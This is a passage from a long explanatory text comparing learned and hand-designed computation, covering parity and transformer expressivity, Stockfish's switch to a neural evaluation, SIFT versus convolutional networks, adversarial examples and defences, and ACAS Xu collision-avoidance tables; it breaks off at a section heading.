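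Abbe and Sandon also prove that in the exceptional case, m = 1, training on one example at a time can learn anything that some efficient algorithm can learn from examples, including hidden parities. The starting weights don't depend on the hidden subset, but a person has to construct them so that the weight updates carry out the steps of an efficient learning algorithm. The network would learn parity by a method that people designed. A claim that gradient training can't find parity is therefore incomplete unless it states the batch size, the noise and the starting weights.

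The size of the subset matters too. If exactly three of 30 bits count, there are only 4,060 candidate subsets. Abbe and Sandon show that noisy gradient descent with large batches can learn the parity of k bits efficiently only if k stays fixed as the input grows.

### Why transformers struggle with the full string

Transformers have trouble with parity even when it is taken over every bit of the input. Chiang and Cholak wrote weights for a two-layer transformer that computes the parity of strings of any length, and it made no mistakes on strings of up to 1,000 bits. In the first layer, an attention head averages the bits to get k/n, where k is the number of ones and n is the string's length. The feedforward block then marks position k. In the second layer, one head gives more attention to odd positions and the other to even ones, and the difference between their outputs shows whether the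 marked position is odd. The string 1011 has three ones, so position 3 is marked and the parity is 1. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) gives a three-layer design.

Training did not find such weights in Chiang and Cholak's experiments. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, trace the difficulty to sensitivity. A function's average sensitivity is the number of bits that would each change the output if flipped alone, averaged over all inputs. For n-bit inputs, it is n for parity, because flipping any bit changes the output. It grows only roughly in proportion to √n for majority, which tests whether more than half of the bits are ones, and it is 1 for a function that copies the first bit.

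Hahn and Rofin prove that if a transformer computes a function as sensitive as parity and is wide compared with its depth, a tiny random change to its weights ruins its output on sufficiently long strings. With outputs of −1 and 1, the average squared change is about as large as if every output had become 0. The weights that compute such a function are therefore isolated points, and training has to find them almost exactly. This also explains why transformers that have learned parity on short strings tend to fail on longer ones.

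Their experiments fit the theory. They trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits and measured how much small changes to the weights affected the output. For parity, the effect grew steadily with length, while for majority and the first bit it was orders of magnitude smaller and hardly grew. Some runs learned parity at 25 bits, and in those the effect rose sharply just as the loss fell to zero.

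Hahn and Rofin state several limits of their theorem. It concerns very long inputs and transformers in which every position can attend to every other, and it describes the good weights without proving that training can't reach them. A preference for less sensitive functions should help whenever the true function has low sensitivity, so it isn't always a defect. Older recurrent networks learn parity easily and extend it to longer strings, because they read one symbol at a time and carry forward a state that can hold the running bit.

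### Teaching the steps

A transformer can get the same advantage by writing down the running state. Each new state depends only on the previous state and one bit, so each step's sensitivity stays small however long the string is. When Hahn and Rofin trained a transformer to write out the parity after every bit, its weights showed little brittleness even at a length of about 300.

Intermediate steps also make the parity of a hidden subset of bits learnable. In *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) trained transformers to compute the parity of a randomly chosen half of the bits in a string. Some of the transformers also saw intermediate answers during training, starting with the parities of pairs of relevant bits, then the parities of pairs of those results, and so on up to the final answer. These transformers learned the task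 easily, while one trained without the intermediate answers showed no sign of learning the 32-bit version after more than two million training steps.

The number of candidates at each stage helps explain the gap. There are about 601 million ways to choose 16 bits out of 32, but only 496 ways to choose a pair. The first intermediate answer depends on one pair, so a network can find that pair without identifying the other 14 of the 16 bits. Each later answer depends on just two earlier ones.

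In use, the model must produce the intermediate answers itself, so an early mistake can make all the later ones wrong. Wies and colleagues show that the final error rate is at most the sum of the error rates of the steps. Sixteen bits need 15 pairings, so an error rate of 0.1% per step gives at most 1.5% at the end. They then prove, for a simple recurrent network, that the number of training steps needed grows only polynomially with the length of the input. The proof extends from parity to every function in P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, because a circuit of polynomial size can compute any such function on inputs of a given length, and the output of each gate can serve as an intermediate answer.

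The result for P is weaker than it sounds, because somebody must already have the circuit to supply those answers, and in the parity task somebody must already know which bits count. Kim and Suzuki show that a one-layer transformer can learn a hidden parity even faster, in a single update. But they fixed the feedforward block in advance to compute the parity of two bits, so training only had to find which two earlier tokens to attend to at each step. They also prove that a model can learn in a few updates from steps it generates itself, if extra data lets it check whether those steps are sound. This is closer to rewarding language models for correct final answers when nobody has written out the reasoning.

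### What one pass can compute

In every case so far, suitable weights have existed. But for some problems, there may be no weights that let a transformer answer correctly in one pass. Researchers usually study these problems by comparing transformers with circuits. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, explain that circuits are a natural match because a transformer does a lot of work in parallel but only a fixed number of stages in sequence.

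TC⁰ is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates whose depth stays below a fixed limit however long the input gets. Depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. Every gate except NOT may have any number of inputs. There is one circuit for each input length n, and the number of gates may grow at most polynomially with n.

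According to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), Merrill and Sabharwal proved an upper bound on one-pass transformers, expressed in a logic that corresponds to TC⁰. The bound assumes that the number of layers is fixed and that the network stores each number with precision proportional to log n, where n is the number of input tokens. For a million tokens, log₂ n is about 20 bits. The precision limit is necessary because a single number with unlimited digits could hold the entire input. Under these assumptions, small circuits with majority gates can compute each layer's averages and sums at a fixed depth, so a fixed number of layers has a fixed total depth. The weights are constants in the circuit, so the bound applies to both trained and hand-set weights.

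*Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) shows that transformers can come close to the bound. With blank tokens added to the input, a transformer with fixed width and logarithmic precision can compute everything in a version of TC⁰ whose circuits are easy to generate. This transformer is more powerful than one with fixed precision and logarithmic width, so precision and width are not interchangeable.

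Parity is in TC⁰ because the hand-set network with thresholds 0.5, 1.5 and so on is a depth-two circuit of threshold gates, and majority gates with some constant inputs can imitate those thresholds. The usual failure to learn parity is therefore a failure of training, at least for ordinary attention. However, Hahn and Rofin note that a simplified transformer in which each head attends to exactly one position provably can't represent parity.

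Parity is easy to compute in parallel because the order of the bits doesn't matter, so a circuit only has to count the ones. Order does matter in the object-swapping task from BIG-Bench Hard. If Ann swaps with Bob and then Bob swaps with Carl, they end up with different objects than if the same two swaps happen in the opposite order. Most complexity theorists believe that TC⁰ circuits can't follow an arbitrarily long list of such swaps among five people. They also believe that TC⁰ circuits can't work out the output of an arbitrary circuit, which seems to require evaluating its gates in sequence. But nobody has proved that any problem in P lies outside TC⁰, so the claim that no weights can solve these problems in one pass rests on a conjecture.

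The bound also concerns inputs of unlimited length. A transformer with enough layers can handle any list of up to a million swaps by combining neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on for about 20 rounds. The number of rounds grows only logarithmically with the length of the list, but the number of layers is fixed once the network is built.

### Writing steps down, keeping notes and calling programs

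A chain of thought lets a model do more steps in sequence without more layers, because each pass can start from what the previous one wrote. A model that tracks swaps can write down who holds what after every swap, which leaves each pass little to compute. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* reports that, with logarithmic precision and a polynomial number of written steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. If TC⁰ is smaller than P, as most theorists believe, then written steps let transformers solve some problems that no setting of the weights could solve without them.

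Many earlier proofs assumed unusually precise numbers or attention heads that attend only to the highest-scoring positions. Real models spread their attention over more positions and round their numbers heavily. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) proves a similar result under these more realistic conditions. The transformers in the proof simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape one cell at a time according to a fixed table of rules.

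The transformer writes one token for each step of the Turing machine it simulates. The token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To simulate the next step, the transformer needs the symbol at the machine's current position on the tape. It computes that position from the recorded moves, then searches the earlier tokens for the most recent one that records a symbol written there. Each stage of the search halves the possibilities, so the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. The width also grows logarithmically. Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that a common 16-bit number format is precise enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens.

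Each of these networks works only up to a chosen number of steps, and a longer computation needs a somewhat larger network. The transformer can relax that limit by occasionally writing a summary of the machine's tape, state and position, discarding the earlier tokens, and continuing from the summary. The required network size then depends on how much memory the computation uses instead of how long it runs.

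Brösamle and Eckstein tested whether training finds networks that behave this way. They trained small transformers to imitate a standard search method for Sudoku, which tries a digit, follows the consequences and backs up after a contradiction. Six layers were enough for models that wrote summaries. Models of the same size that kept the whole chain of thought did badly on puzzles that needed up to 16,384 tokens. Increasing the depth to eight layers solved the problem, but using 32-bit numbers made almost no difference, in line with the new theory.

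A larger model that used summaries was trained only on puzzles that needed at most 4,096 tokens. It then solved 92 of the 100 hardest test puzzles, using between one and nine million tokens on each. This success depended on the fact that harder Sudoku puzzles take longer to search but need no more memory. Brösamle and Eckstein caution that their theorems show which weights exist, not which weights training will find, and they give simple automata as an example of tasks where the theory is too optimistic.

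A model can also use another program to do the computation. To find the parity of a million bits, it can write a short loop that flips a variable at every 1, have a computer run it, and copy the answer. The network's depth then limits only how it writes the program and reads the result. Like the NAND unit with its outside memory, the full system is partly learned and partly designed. Its reliability also depends on whether the model writes the loop correctly and whether it uses a program at all.

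### Gödel's theorem and machines that learn

More steps and more memory don't remove every limit. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. A related result, Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, has been used to argue that human minds can do something no machine can.

Gödel's theorem applies to any formal system F that contains basic arithmetic, is consistent (never proves a contradiction) and has theorems that a program can list. For every such F, Gödel constructed a sentence G that amounts to "F does not prove this sentence". Because F is consistent, it doesn't prove G, so G is true. The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that the mind is not a machine, because a person can see that G is true while a machine that works by the rules of F can't prove it.

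The physicist Roger Penrose argued in his 1994 book *Shadows of the Mind* that Gödel's limit applies even to machines that learn, and so aren't stuck with the rules their makers wrote. He imagined robots that learn mathematics by a known, computable procedure, which could include a simulated environment and random choices. Because the procedure is computable, a program can list every statement that such robots would ever assert as beyond doubt, and these statements behave like the theorems of a formal system. If the robots knew how they had come about and trusted their own assertions, they would accept the Gödel sentence of that system, but that sentence can't be on the list. Penrose concluded that human mathematicians, who in his view could accept it, are not computable systems of this kind.

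Penrose was right that learning does not free a machine from the limits of computation. A training program turns code, data and a random seed into weights, and another program turns the weights and an input into an output. Running one program after the other is still a computation. This holds even if the data came from people whose minds do something uncomputable, as Penrose believes, because a training set is a finite list and a program can contain any finite list. If a deployed system keeps consulting people, the argument applies only to the machine's part of the work.

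His conclusion about people is much more doubtful. Hilary Putnam had already pointed out in 1960 that Gödel's reasoning establishes only that G is true if F is consistent. A machine that works by the rules of F can usually prove this conditional too. To assert G itself, a person has to know that F is consistent, which may be very hard to establish if F is complicated. People have also proposed systems of axioms that turned out to be inconsistent.

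Penrose's version for learning machines is meant to avoid this difficulty, since someone might know the training procedure without understanding the system it produces. But a developer can have the code, data and seed of a theorem-proving network and still be unable to show that it will never output a false statement. David Chalmers, replying to Penrose in 1995, rejected the assumption that we can know beyond doubt that our own mathematical judgement is sound. He argued that this assumption leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not the mind is a computer. People may still be computable systems that can't verify their own soundness. Gödel thought his theorem left open the possibility that some mathematical problems are unsolvable for any human mind.

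The argument also doesn't apply to machines that make mistakes. Turing told the London Mathematical Society in the same 1947 lecture that the theorems rule out a machine that is both infallible and intelligent, but don't limit how intelligent a machine can be if it doesn't claim to be infallible. A language model that proposes a new axiom is in much the same position as a mathematician who does so. In both cases the axiom may extend what can be proved, but it may also be wrong.

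## Chess evaluation and image features: learned knowledge in place of hand-built knowledge

Nobody has a short, exact procedure for judging who stands better in a chess position or for telling a dog from a wolf in a photograph, as we do for addition and parity. Programmers spent decades writing down what they knew about these problems, and learned networks have since replaced most of that work. The cleanest comparison of the two approaches comes from Stockfish, the chess program that lost to AlphaZero, because its developers replaced only one part.

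### What the hand-built evaluation computed

Like Samuel's checkers program, Stockfish looks ahead and scores the positions it reaches. Chess programmers call the scoring part the evaluation. The crudest evaluation only counts pieces, with 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. Claude Shannon wrote in 1950 that chess had no known simple and exact evaluation and probably never would (quoted in Cafiero, 2026, *Chess*). He thought a program could still add up general principles, although each probably had counterexamples.

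Stockfish's hand-built evaluation added up dozens of such principles. In the Stockfish 12 source code archived by Debian, most of them have one value for the middlegame and another for the endgame, and the program blends the two totals according to how many pieces remain. A pawn is worth about 200 units on this scale.

| Feature | Middlegame | Endgame |
|---|---|---|
| Rook on a file without pawns | +48 | +27 |
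| Knight with no useful squares to go to | −62 | −81 |
| Knight or bishop attacks an enemy rook | +89 | +119 |
| Passed pawn one step from promotion | +277 | +260 |

Pawn structure had its own file of penalties. In a later version of the code, Hugging Face's *pawns.cpp*, the penalty for a doubled pawn (one behind another of the same colour) is 11 units in the middlegame and 51 in the endgame.

The code for king safety is more elaborate and counts danger points for each king. An enemy rook that can safely give check on the next move adds 1,084, and each weakly defended square near the king adds 185. If the enemy has no queen, the code subtracts 873. Once the danger D passes 100, the code takes D²/4,096 off the middlegame score and D/16 off the endgame score. A danger of 2,000 therefore lowers the middlegame score by about 977 units, nearly five pawns. Without the enemy queen, the same position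 would have a danger of at most 1,127, and the reduction would be at most 310 units. Squaring the danger reflects chess players' knowledge that several attackers together are worth more than the sum of their separate threats.

According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, experts wrote the evaluation terms and then tuned them with Fishtest, the project's system for playing huge numbers of games between versions. The experts chose what to measure and used game results to help set how much each term counted, which can produce numbers like 873 that few people would arrive at by thinking about chess.

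### The network that replaced it

In August 2020 the developers added a small neural network as an alternative evaluation, called NNUE for "efficiently updatable neural network". Programmers of shogi engines had used the idea first. The network's inputs contain no chess concepts such as passed pawns or king danger. Each input stands for one combination of a king's square, another piece and that piece's square, and is either on or off. This gives 64 × 10 × 64 = 40,960 inputs for each side's king. According to the wiki page *Stockfish NNUE*, the first layer adds up the lists of weights for all the inputs that are on. The result is a list of 256 numbers for each side, and much smaller layers then turn the two lists into a single score.

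This layout makes the network fast enough for a program that examines millions of positions per second. With all the pieces on the board, 30 inputs are on for each king. When a knight moves, one input turns off and another turns on, so the program subtracts one list of weights from the old total and adds another, instead of adding up all 30 again. A king move takes more computation because it changes every input for that king.

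Both evaluations worked with the same search, so the developers could play one against the other. In the first reported test, with ten seconds per player and a tenth of a second extra per move, the version with the network won 24,193 games, lost 8,543 and drew 27,264, a gain of 92.8 Elo points with a margin of error of about two points. A second test of 40,000 games, with twice the time and eight processor threads, showed a gain of 89.5 points. These gains already account for the network's slower evaluation, which left time for fewer positions. By the release of Stockfish 12, the developers had also tuned the rest of the engine to suit the network. Stockfish 12 won at least ten times as many game pairs as it lost against version 11, where a pair is normally two games from the same opening with the colours reversed.

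The hand-built code remained in use for three more years. Stockfish 12 used it to evaluate positions in which one side was ahead by more than about two and a half pawns, and used the network for more balanced ones. If the hand-built code then scored a lopsided position as close, the program evaluated it with the network instead. The hand-built code was less accurate but faster, and speed mattered more in nearly decided positions.

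The developers deleted the hand-built evaluation in the summer of 2023. According to the accompanying explanation, reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*, the code made up roughly a quarter of Stockfish, and removing it lowered its rating by about 2 Elo points in three tests of 100,000 games each. The developers had kept the code partly in the hope that it would suggest new inputs for the network, but this "did not materialize". A copy of the project's documentation, *SF wiki exploration*, puts the old evaluation about 250 Elo points behind the network, a gap at which the weaker side would score about 19% under the Elo formula. Comparing this with the 90 points of 2020 isn't entirely fair to the old code, because the developers had stopped working on it while they kept improving the network.

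Stockfish 16.1 was the first release without the hand-built evaluation code. It added a second, smaller network for positions that are easy to decide, the last thing the hand-built code had been used for.

### Where the network's knowledge comes from

The first networks were trained on millions of positions, each scored by a search of moderate depth. They learned to estimate, without searching, the scores that the search had computed by examining many positions, much as AlphaZero's network learned from its own search. The search needed an evaluation function, and in 2020 the obvious choice was the hand-built one, so the early networks probably inherited part of its knowledge.

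Later Stockfish networks learned from the evaluations of a different program, Leela Chess Zero, which is open source, follows AlphaZero's design and learned chess through self-play. According to the Chessprogramming Wiki, the Leela team supplied billions of training positions for Stockfish 14 in 2021. The Stockfish project reports that by version 18 the training set held over 100 billion positions with Leela's evaluations. The latest networks train on hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored by a strong Leela network.

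Stockfish's small network is trained to imitate a larger one that is too slow to run at every position of a deep search. The larger network evaluates a single position more accurately than the small one could at first, but the small one is fast enough for Stockfish to use millions of times per second. Very little of how the small network evaluates a rook or an exposed king now comes from values that people wrote.

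### What people still design

Stockfish's search is still designed. It uses alpha-beta, which saves time by skipping moves that can't change the decision. Suppose the program has found a move that guarantees it an advantage of half a pawn. It then starts on another move and finds that one of the opponent's replies would leave it a pawn down. It can drop the second move immediately, because the opponent's other replies can't make that move any better. On the most powerful hardware, Stockfish 18 examines over 500 million positions per second. The developers keep refining the rules for what to skip and how deeply to search.

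People also choose the network's inputs, and some of these now encode chess knowledge again. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (2025) records the addition of "threat inputs", each of which represents a particular piece on one square attacking a particular piece on another. Volunteers worked on the change for more than half a year. One test of 73,728 games measured a gain of 13.9 Elo points.

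The threat inputs resemble the old table, which gave a fixed bonus for attacking a rook with a knight, but they indicate only that the attack exists. Training sets its value, which depends on the squares involved and the rest of the position. Like the table of best moves in tic-tac-toe, the inputs save computation without adding information. Without them, a shallow network would have to use some of its limited capacity to work out, for example, that a pawn blocks a bishop's diagonal, and a deeper network would slow the search.

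Stockfish 19, which Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026) dates to 5 September 2026, goes further in the same direction. The developers added inputs for pairs of pawns, removed some redundant threat inputs, and retired the second network because it had done poorly in some positions. In Stockfish's tests, the release gained up to 44 Elo points over version 18, which had gained up to 46 over version 17. Both releases changed other parts of the engine or the training, so these totals don't measure the effect of the inputs alone.

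### Turning a patch of an image into numbers

Image recognition went through a similar change eight years earlier, but on a much larger scale. Recognizing an object is difficult because its pixels change greatly when the light changes or the camera moves. Before 2012, most systems dealt with this by computing hand-designed descriptors, lists of numbers that stay roughly the same under such changes. The best known was SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform), a four-step method that David Lowe introduced in 1999 and described in full in *Distinctive Image Features from Scale-Invariant Keypoints* (2004).

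1. The program blurs the image by different amounts, subtracts neighbouring versions from each other, and looks for points where the difference is larger or smaller than at all neighbouring points and blur levels. These keypoints tend to sit on spots and corners, and the blur level gives their size.
2. At each keypoint, it finds the main direction in which brightness changes and turns the patch so that this direction always points the same way.
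3. It divides the patch into a 4 × 4 grid. In each cell it sorts the brightness changes into eight directions and adds up their strengths. This gives 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers.
4. It scales the 128 numbers so that their squares add up to 1, cuts off any above 0.2, and scales again.

Each step deals with an unwanted variation that Lowe could specify. If a row of pixels has the values 10, 10, 60, 60, the jump in the middle is 50. Adding 20 to every pixel leaves the jump at 50, so a uniform change in brightness has no effect. Doubling every pixel doubles the jump, but the scaling in step 4 removes the factor of two. Small shifts in position have little effect because a jump counts the same anywhere within its cell, apart from some smoothing at the edges.

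A recognition system of that period then summarised the thousands of descriptors in an image and passed the summary to a learned classifier. Learning determined only how to group the features and how much each one counted towards each category.

A convolutional network learns the features as well. Its basic part is a filter, a small grid of weights that slides across the image and computes a weighted sum at every position. For example, a one-row filter with weights −1, 0 and 1 detects edges. On a row of pixels with brightnesses 10, 10, 60 and 60, it gives 50 at both positions where it fits, and it gives 0 wherever brightness is constant. Training sets these weights together with those of all the later layers, so nobody has to write them by hand. Later filters slide over the outputs of earlier ones, so they can respond to combinations of edges, and filters in still later layers can respond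 to combinations of those combinations.

### The ImageNet result of 2012

The 2012 ImageNet competition gave entrants about 1.2 million hand-labelled training photographs in 1,000 categories. An entry could make five guesses per test image, and its top-5 error was the share of images for which all five were wrong. The winning neural network had a top-5 error of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which combined SIFT with several other hand-designed descriptors.

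*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes the winner. The network, later known as AlexNet, had 60 million weights in eight layers, and training took five to six days on two graphics cards made for computer games. The 15.3% error rate came from averaging seven networks, two of which had first trained on a larger set of ImageNet pictures. Five networks without the extra pictures got 16.4%, and one alone got 18.2%, so the extra data and the averaging explain only a small part of the winner's lead over the runner-up.

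By 2015 a much deeper network had cut the error to 3.6%. A person who had practised on the task got about 5% wrong, much of it from confusing similar categories such as breeds of dog. The competition ended in 2017, and the test is now too easy, and its labels too unreliable, to separate good systems. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar collected new test images by the original procedure and found that accuracy on a single guess dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points. The ranking of the systems hardly changed, so the progress was real, although the original scores overstated how accurate the systems would be on new images.

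Trained networks learned features that designers had missed. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus looked for the image patches that most strongly activated each part of a trained network. The first layer responded to edges and patches of colour, which people had also thought of. Higher layers responded to textures, printed text, dogs' faces and birds' legs. A SIFT descriptor records the directions of edges in a patch and ignores colour, whatever the task. Nobody had written a descriptor for the texture of fur, and it is hard to see how anyone could have written one for every texture and part that helps to separate 1,000 categories.

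The network's local features seem to account for much of its gain over the systems that lost in 2012, even without information about how the parts of an object fit together. Brendel and Bethge tested how well a network could do without that information in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet* (2019). Their network judges small patches separately and adds up the results, ignoring where in the image each patch was, which is similar to how the losing systems worked. With patches of 17 × 17 pixels, it matched AlexNet. A network can therefore score well on ImageNet without recognising the shapes of objects, which is slightly worrying.

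### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, drew a general conclusion from cases like these in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). His argument has roughly four premises:

1. Computation keeps getting much cheaper.
2. Search and learning keep improving as they get more computation.
3. Building in human knowledge helps at first, but the gains level off, and the knowledge often makes it harder to use more computation.
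4. Researchers tend to plan as if the available computation were fixed, although it grows a great deal over a period only slightly longer than a typical project.

He concluded that general methods eventually perform best, and that researchers should build systems that can find knowledge instead of building the knowledge in. The lesson is bitter for researchers because much of their cleverest work is eventually replaced.

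Stockfish's deleted code fits Sutton's argument well. It made up a quarter of the program and had been refined over many years, but it added only about 2 Elo points once the network was good enough. Sutton counts search among the general methods, and alpha-beta search would work as well for checkers, so the usual objection that Stockfish still depends on a designed search doesn't count against his argument.

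The threat inputs are a better counterexample. They are specific to chess, people designed them, and they improved a network that already had an enormous amount of training data. Premise 4 may explain why. A chess engine and its opponent both have to choose their moves on a given processor within a given time. More computing power for training doesn't remove this limit, so it can still help to give the network something it would otherwise have to compute. This advantage might disappear with much faster processors, as might the advantage of any shortcut.

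Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, objected in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that people had moved their ingenuity elsewhere. In convolution, for example, a filter slides over the image with the same weights everywhere, because the designers knew that a dog looks like a dog in either corner. Sharing weights this way means that AlexNet's first layer, which has 96 filters of 11 × 11 pixels in three colours, needs only about 35,000 weights, including offsets. Connecting every pixel value separately to every unit in that layer would take about 44 billion. People also collected and labelled the images, and Krizhevsky and colleagues added cropped and mirrored versions, which in effect supplied the knowledge that a mirrored dog is still a dog.

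The value of convolution depends on the amount of data. Dosovitskiy, Beyer, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2020), in *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut images into squares and fed them to a transformer, which has hardly any built-in assumptions about images. It did worse than convolutional networks of similar size when trained on ImageNet alone, which has about a million images, but better when trained on about 300 million. Sutton's argument predicts this result but leaves out cases where data is scarce. If only a million images exist, as may be true of a rare disease or a new instrument, the designed structure is still the better choice.

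Hand-designed features can outperform learned ones when data are scarce enough. In *Scaling the Scattering Transform* (2017), Oyallon, Belilovsky and Zagoruyko replaced the first layers of a network with fixed mathematical filters. With small training sets, the result was more accurate than a fully learned network. Similarly, in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)* (2021), Tramèr and Boneh added noise during training to protect the people whose data they used, which made each example less informative. Under moderate privacy requirements, simple classifiers on hand-designed features beat deep networks trained from scratch. To catch up, the deep networks needed either far more private data or features learned from public images. Such learned features are now easy to get for many tasks, so hand-designed ones probably win less often than they used to.

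### Images made to fool a network

Comparing average accuracy leaves out how easily a system can be fooled. In *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba, Sutskever and colleagues showed that pixel changes too small for people to notice could make networks misclassify images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy then gave a simple method for this in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They calculated whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the network's error, then moved every value by the same tiny amount in the harmful direction. One network went from 57.7% confident that a picture showed a panda to 99.3% confident that it showed a gibbon.

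A weighted sum can explain why such small changes matter. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If a classifier multiplies each value by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results, changing one value by 0.007 moves the sum by only 0.00007. But if every value changes by that amount, and each change has the same sign as its weight, the sum moves by about 10.5. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically move the sum by about 0.03, which is why ordinary noise rarely causes the problem.

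This explains why an attack can succeed, but not why networks rely on such delicate evidence in the first place. Ilyas, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the evidence is often good. For a task with two categories, y = 1 and y = −1, they call a feature f useful if it agrees with the category on average:

E[y · f(x)] > 0.

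They call it robustly useful if this still holds after an adversary has made the worst allowed change δ to each image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

A feature can be useful without being robustly useful. For example, faint pixel patterns may be more common in pictures of cats than in pictures of dogs, even though people can't see them and a tiny change to the image reverses them. Training rewards accuracy, so it doesn't discourage a model from using such patterns.

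In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues slightly changed each picture in a training set until a trained network classified it as a randomly chosen category, then labelled it with that category. A picture of a dog might be labelled "cat", for example, so to a person the set looks like photographs with the wrong labels. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on normal, correctly labelled pictures. It got 63% right on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, where guessing gives 10%. The new network can only have learned this from the tiny changes, so they must contain patterns that correlate with the categories in normal pictures.

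The experiment doesn't show that every adversarial example works this way. In a published reply, Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that fool a network, but a new network trained on them learns nothing useful. For the many that do exploit real patterns, the fault lies in the objective, which gave no preference to features that people would recognise.

### Are hand-built features safer?

Designed features don't avoid the problem, even though a person has a reason for each of them. The calculation with 150,528 weights involved no deep network, and it applies to any classifier that adds up many small pieces of evidence, including those used with hand-designed features. Attackers had also been fooling designed systems for years. Spammers learned to add innocent words to their messages, and Do, Kijak, Furon and Amsaleg, in *Deluding Image Recognition in SIFT-Based CBIR Systems* (2010), altered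 pictures so that a SIFT-based copy-detection system failed to recognise them. Lowe had designed SIFT to be stable under changes of light and viewpoint, but an adversary can make other changes.

An advantage of designed features is that we can work out which changes to an image won't affect them. Anyone can check on paper that adding 20 to every pixel doesn't change a SIFT descriptor, as long as no pixel reaches its maximum. There is no similar calculation for AlexNet's output. But this advantage covers only the changes the designer thought of, and in 2012 designed features were 11 points less accurate than AlexNet.

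The most successful defence changes the training objective. Madry, Makelov, Schmidt and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained networks to minimise

E[max over δ of L(x + δ, y)],

where L is the loss and δ may change each pixel value by at most ε. In practice, the training program attacks every image before learning from it. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, their network still got about 46% right under attack. An ordinary network gets almost nothing right under these conditions. The defence also cost some accuracy on unaltered pictures, as we would expect if it stops the network from using fragile but informative patterns.

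Progress since then has been slow and has required a lot of computing. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer, Parasyris and Kailkhura (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached about 74% on the same test with much larger networks and a great deal of artificial training data. They extrapolate that accuracy will level off near 90%, and they call the amount of computing needed to get there impractical. People also got only about 90% of the attacked pictures right, because some of the changes make a small picture actually look like something else. Another method from 2024, MeanSparse, raised the figure to about 75% by suppressing small variations inside an already trained network. Work in 2025 extended adversarial training to models that learn from web images and their captions, and *Double Visual Defense* reported large gains over earlier models of that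 kind.

All these figures depend on the attacks the researchers tried. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine recently accepted defences and broke six completely and one partly, mostly because the defences hid the harmful direction from the attack without removing it. A measured robustness of 75% therefore means the true worst-case accuracy on those test pictures is at most 75%, and only a proof can guarantee a minimum.

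## Aircraft collision avoidance: what can be proved about a table and about a network

Proving a minimum accuracy for an image classifier is hard partly because its input consists of thousands of pixel values. Some of the most frequently verified networks take only five numbers as input. These networks are part of a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that issues turn instructions to an unmanned aircraft when another aircraft comes close. A lookup table already did the same job, so we can compare what people can prove about the table and about the networks.

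### How the table was made

*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes the table. Seven quantities define an encounter: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The system can give five advisories: "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), or a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second).

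The developers wrote a model of how encounters unfold. It gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) that advisory a in situation s leads to situation s′, and a cost c(s, a), which is high for a collision and low for an unnecessary alert. Dynamic programming then calculates the expected total cost of each advisory:

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min over a′ of Q(s′, a′).

This resembles the backward calculation for tic-tac-toe, except that the program averages over chance events instead of assuming the opponent makes the best move. In flight, the system issues the advisory with the lowest cost.

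The table therefore also came from optimisation, and nobody chose its entries one by one. It counts as designed because the entries follow from a model and costs that people wrote down. It differs from a network in how easily people can inspect it. Each entry in the full table has a stated meaning, and a program can check it against the formula. For a situation between two grid points, the system uses the nearest one, so a program could test a claim about the table's advice by going through every grid point. The check is less simple in flight, because the system averages over several possible situations to allow for imprecise sensors. A single weight in a network has no such meaning, and the network's output can change anywhere between two tested inputs.

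Even a complete check of the table wouldn't prove that aircraft following it never collide, because the model of how aircraft move may be wrong. In 2015, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues worked out when the advice of ACAS X, the wider family of systems, is safe under a precise set of assumptions. They found that in some cases the version then in development gave advice that conflicted with their safety theorem.

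### From gigabytes to megabytes

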